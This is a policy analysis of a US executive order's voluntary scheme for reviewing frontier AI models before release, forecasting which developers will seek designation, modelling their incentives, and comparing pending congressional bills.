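The few companies with the strongest closed models will very likely keep giving officials early access while they think the department might use export controls again (about 90%). OpenAI and Google have already given it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that developers have probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The framework also relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen, Council on Foreign Relations), Ferren expects leading developers to take part partly to prevent stricter regulation. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, adds that the government's role in choosing trusted partners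 gives participants a competitive advantage.

Cooperation does not remove the threat, though. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, recounts that the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 came after another company found a jailbreak. That company alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. At best, then, a cooperative developer gets a lower chance of government action. The decision rule set out earlier can allow for this. Let r be the share of the risk that cooperation removes. A developer that is sure its model is covered gains by cooperating when

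rqF + s > k + d

Here q is the chance of government action, F the resulting loss, s any other benefit of designation, k the cost of asking for designation, and d the cost of designation itself. With the earlier figures of $5 million for k, $40 million for d, $200 million for F and nothing for s, and if cooperation halves the risk, asking is worthwhile for the developer only if q is above 45%. If F is $1 billion, as it might be for a company about to go public, the threshold falls to 9%.

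This prediction would be wrong if, while the department still seemed ready to act, a leading company released its strongest closed model without giving officials access.

These companies will probably also come forward late, within two months of the planned public release (about 80%). Officials have reportedly encouraged this, and a company that asks earlier exposes its model for longer to get an answer that may change with further training. Developers have resisted long reviews. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, notes that some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14. The prediction is wrong if most first requests arrive more than two months before release.

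Late requests leave defenders little time. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues from the Atlantic Council think tank, Raul Brens Jr. points out that Washington needed roughly two months to coordinate a response to Mythos and asks whether 30 days is enough. Ferren similarly argues that finding software flaws is often easier than installing the patches, which school districts and water plants struggle to do.

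### Small and open-weight developers stay out

Developers of open-weight models will almost certainly not submit them for designation (about 95%), because the framework reportedly invites companies to submit closed models. This forecast would be wrong if even one open-weight model received a determination before its release.

Small developers of closed models are a less certain case, but fewer than five of them will probably ask for a determination by the end of 2027 (about 75%). Most have not seen the terms, and asking would also cost them more than it saved. Suppose that a small company would lose $20 million if the government acted against its model, that designation would cost it $10 million and that asking would cost $5 million. Even if government action were certain, cooperation that halved the risk would save the company only $10 million, less than the $15 million it would spend. The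 main reason for doubt is that a bank or insurer might insist on an answer from the NSA before dealing with such a company.

The gap matters for security because weaker or open models can catch up. Ferren notes that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight systems, so reviewing closed models gives defenders a limited head start. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. Some open-weight developers fear the opposite, that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. Both could happen, since a hospital and a start-up may want different things from a model.

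### If the threat fades

The threat of export controls could weaken if, for example, a court ruled that they do not apply to AI models, or the department left them unused for so long that developers stopped worrying. Most of the models that developers still referred would then probably be harmless (about 65%). In the earlier example with q at 0.1, only developers that put the chance of coverage below one sixth had a reason to ask. Companies seem to have used the EPA's Audit Policy in much the same way.

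Confidence in this prediction is modest for two reasons. First, developers of harmless models also need something to gain. If the NSA stops them from advertising a "not covered" answer, hardly anyone will ask, and the scheme would receive few referrals rather than many for harmless models. Second, as long as Congress was considering stricter rules, Ferren's motive of heading them off would remain even after export controls ended. The prediction would be wrong if most of the models referred in the year after the threat disappeared turned out to be covered.

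De Mooy suggests letting companies say that a model has completed the 30-day review, a reward that could replace some of the lost pressure. Unlike a "not covered" answer, this would benefit developers of covered models. If q is 0.1 and cooperation removes the whole risk, the announcement would have to be worth more than $25 million to attract a developer that was sure its model was covered. It could plausibly be worth that much to a large company selling to banks and governments, but not to a small one.

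### Informal contacts and the meaning of take-up

Developers will almost certainly (about 90%) seek informal opinions more often than they request formal determinations. Between 2020 and 2024 the FDA gave about eight informal answers on combination products for every formal one, even though only the formal answers bind the agency. The NSA's formal answer would not bind anyone, so developers would have less reason to request one. Developers can also approach more than one office. Tess deBlanc-Knowles warns in the Atlantic Council collection that the order creates a second track beside the tests run by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, and may confuse companies about which agency to work with. A company that has a testing agreement with CAISI can ask its contacts there for an opinion, although that opinion would not bind the NSA.

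To refute this, officials would have to publish counts of both kinds of contact, and a phone call leaves little to count.

High take-up would also be poor evidence that the scheme finds dangerous models (about 85%). Suppose ten models in a year could do serious harm, six made by participating companies and four by open-weight or little-known developers. If the participants refer all six and the tests reveal the danger in five, officials can truthfully report full take-up among participants even though they have missed half the dangerous models. And if the developers already knew about the danger in those five, the tests found nothing new. The Fable 5 case illustrates the problem, since a company outside the evaluations found the jailbreak that alarmed officials.

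High take-up might even make the tests worse. Nguyen warns that too broad a definition of a covered model would overwhelm the few people able to evaluate one, while too narrow a definition would let dangerous models through. The number of serious weaknesses that officials found and the developer had missed would be better evidence of success than take-up. Take-up would still be a useful measure if that number rose and fell with it, and if later incidents seldom involved models that nobody had referred.

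### How far the older cases apply to AI

One objection to these predictions is that tax offices deal with millions of taxpayers, while AI has very few leading firms. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers, and the same government deals with each of them at every release. These companies might cooperate without a binding answer or a safe harbour, because officials can reward or punish their behaviour at the next release.

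Suppose a developer gains $40 million by skipping one review but then loses $10 million in goodwill at each later release, for as long as the policy and the officials behind it remain in place. If there is a 90% chance that both remain from one release to the next, the expected loss is $90 million, so the developer cooperates. If the chance is 70%, the expected loss is about $23 million, so it skips the review. Repeated dealings with officials therefore make the largest companies more likely to participate, but only while they expect the policy to last. They also reduce the need for formal requests.

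Dealing repeatedly with one government can hurt a company too, because a dispute over another matter may affect its next review. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's, yet the government treated the two very differently, and asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after their dispute over military use.

Reddy raises a different objection, that if the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government. This gives developers a real incentive to engage, especially companies just behind the frontier, but the incentive weakens each time a company does so. If the NSA tells a company that a model scoring 60 on the company's own hacking tests is not covered and one scoring 80 is, the company knows roughly where the line falls, provided its tests resemble the NSA's. After a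 few releases it has little left to ask, while a newcomer still doesn't know where the line is. Secrecy should therefore produce a burst of early requests, mostly from companies that release models often, and give those companies an advantage that others can't buy.

The last difference is that models change after release, whereas a completed company purchase does not. Nguyen notes that a model's abilities shift with further training, supporting software and the setting in which people use it, so a model that seems unremarkable when tested alone could become a potent hacking tool inside an automated pipeline. De Mooy would extend designation to whole systems of interacting AI agents and hold whoever assembles them accountable. The possibility of later changes reduces the value of a determination more than it affects who asks for one. The person best placed to ask about a pipeline may be the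 customer who built it, but section 3 of the order offers a determination only to developers with models under development.

### Voluntary review, mandatory testing or licensing in disguise

Supporters of voluntary review say that it is enough for now. Kit Conklin, another contributor to the Atlantic Council collection, considers it far better than broad licensing because it lets the United States reduce the risks without giving up its lead over China. Nguyen makes the best practical case, arguing that only the companies that build frontier models can see what those models can do. Voluntary access lets the government see it too, provided both sides treat the arrangement as real collaboration. OpenAI and Google have given that access, which supports the argument, but it is weaker evidence that companies would keep giving access without the threat of export controls.

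Voluntary promises will soon face an early test. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of September's nonbinding White House accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until the end of December to hire external safety auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Meeting these deadlines would be modest evidence for the voluntary approach, because hiring an auditor costs a large company little and the president is watching, while missing them would be stronger evidence against it.

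Sexton argues for mandatory testing because the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and a voluntary scheme lets a developer walk away at any time. The memo proposes either that CAISI decide whether a model is safe to release, or that the government license private auditors to check developers' claims. Sexton acknowledges that government agencies can take years to act, that an administration could use its power over releases for political ends, and that auditors paid by the companies they audit may approve everything. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year.

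Some developers have asked for mandatory rules. Khan explains that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would require an evaluation before release, though the evaluator could not block the model. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter regime in which the government could block or reverse a deployment.

Much of the cost of a review comes from losing sales to rivals that do not wait, which helps explain why companies might support mandatory testing. If $30 million of the $40 million cost of designation is sales lost to competitors, a rule that makes everyone wait reduces the cost to about $10 million. But supporting mandatory testing does not commit companies to a strict version. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers because it would arguably make a dangerous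 release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

Others think the government already licenses models without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and says nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and time limits, from discretion based on relationships and often politics. The licensing description fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but it fits small and open-weight developers poorly because they can release models without review.

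The licensing complaint is about the present system, so people who accept the complaint can still favour either voluntary or mandatory rules. The choice depends largely on how much damage an unreferred model could do before Congress could pass a law and an agency could hire the staff to apply it. Voluntary review can quickly get officials to review the strongest closed models. Only a mandatory rule covers a company that has a dangerous model and prefers not to report it, but developers would need a published test before they could be expected to comply.

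### Changes that would make asking more worthwhile

With a public outer threshold, developers would know when to refer a model without learning the secret test. De Mooy proposes a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, and points to export controls on encryption, under which the government published limits on key length but kept its assessment methods classified. The draft Great American AI Act offers one possible set of criteria, using 10²⁶ training operations and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, covering only developers with gross revenue above $50 million.

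The screen would help officials interpret a developer's silence. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year, 12 exceed the public line, and eight of those 12, and no others, meet the secret threshold. Without the line, officials who know nothing else about a silent developer's model would estimate a 20% chance that it is covered. With the line, they would estimate 67% for a model above it and zero for one below. The NSA could concentrate on the 12 models above the line, and developers of the others could stop worrying. Some developers would keep their models just under the line, as they can in the EU, so the NSA would still need to be able to designate a model below it.

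A deadline with a default answer would make the scheme easier to plan around. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release its model unless the government names a legal authority for restricting it and states its reasons. The FDA's experience with combination products suggests that officials would meet such a deadline but return more requests as incomplete. They could also be overloaded. Khan argues that the requirement in OpenAI's proposal, which has a similar default, is only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. If staff can finish ten reviews in a month and 14 requests arrive, four models would be released without review. For classification, a default that protects the developer only until the government answers would be safer.

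An answer that bound every federal agency would do most to attract developers with covered models. The officials who acted against Fable 5 had not taken part in its earlier evaluations, so a developer has reason to doubt that satisfying one agency will satisfy the others. In the earlier example, if a binding answer let cooperation remove all of the risk instead of half, the q at which a covered developer comes forward would fall from 45% to 22.5%. The president could instruct agencies to respect the NSA's answers, but section 5 of the order leaves each agency's legal authority intact and gives developers nothing to enforce in court. A lasting guarantee would need a law, which would not bind states or foreign governments. The law would also need an exception for new evidence such as a jailbreak, with clear rules about who could invoke it, because officials would probably have invoked such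 an exception in June.

Limits on the reuse of submitted information would make it less risky for developers to request designation, especially market leaders and companies in a dispute with the government. The order already calls for limits on how officials use covered models that developers share with them, and the framework could extend these limits to the information in requests. Officials would have to remain free to act on an imminent danger, but the rules could stop them from using a request in a procurement dispute or an unrelated investigation. The NSA may resist such limits. Jen Roberts, writing in the Atlantic Council collection, expects the benchmarking to give the government a significant intelligence advantage and to influence its offensive doctrine. A developer with many foreign customers may not want to help with that, and a promise to keep its information from competitors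 would not reassure it.

If a developer honestly referred its model, a safe harbour would protect it from penalties over the model's classification. This would attract nobody if developers had nothing to fear from not referring their models, so a safe harbour would work best alongside a power to call in unreferred models, as it does in foreign investment review. The protection should not extend to harm the model causes, because a developer with blanket immunity would have less reason to keep improving its safeguards. According to Khan, OpenAI has itself proposed accepting liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbour.

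The agencies could set a deadline and restrict reuse under the present order. They could also publish, as De Mooy asks, yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Those figures would test several of the predictions above. But there are only about five leading developers, so readers could often guess which company a figure referred to, and officials might have to delay publishing some details.

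### Whether the bills in Congress let a developer ask

None of the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026 appears to centre on developers asking for their models to be classified. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals and mentions no procedure for a developer to ask whether its model is covered. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in what a developer must do before release.

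The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An application would be a kind of request, but for permission, and releasing the model without applying would be illegal. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version, which sorts duties into tiers, each adding to the ones below. The bill lets the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensed auditor that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Sexton objects that the July bill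 did not require anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. A developer seeking reassurance would therefore get an auditor's opinion but no answer from the government.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and states' freedom to adopt stronger protections. Like the comparison of the three bills, it does not mention requests for classification. Evaluators inside a company would make such requests less necessary, because the company could raise a doubtful case with people who already knew the model. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months,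 so a developer with a model due in 2027 would still depend on the executive order.

A procedure for requesting classification would be useful under any of these bills, because a developer near the boundary of a mandatory regime faces penalties for guessing wrong. Letting developers ask, with a deadline for the regulator's answer and protection from penalties if they rely on it, would place little burden on the regulator if a published test settled the easy cases. The FDA already works this way with combination products, where most companies classify their own product and only the doubtful cases go to the agency.
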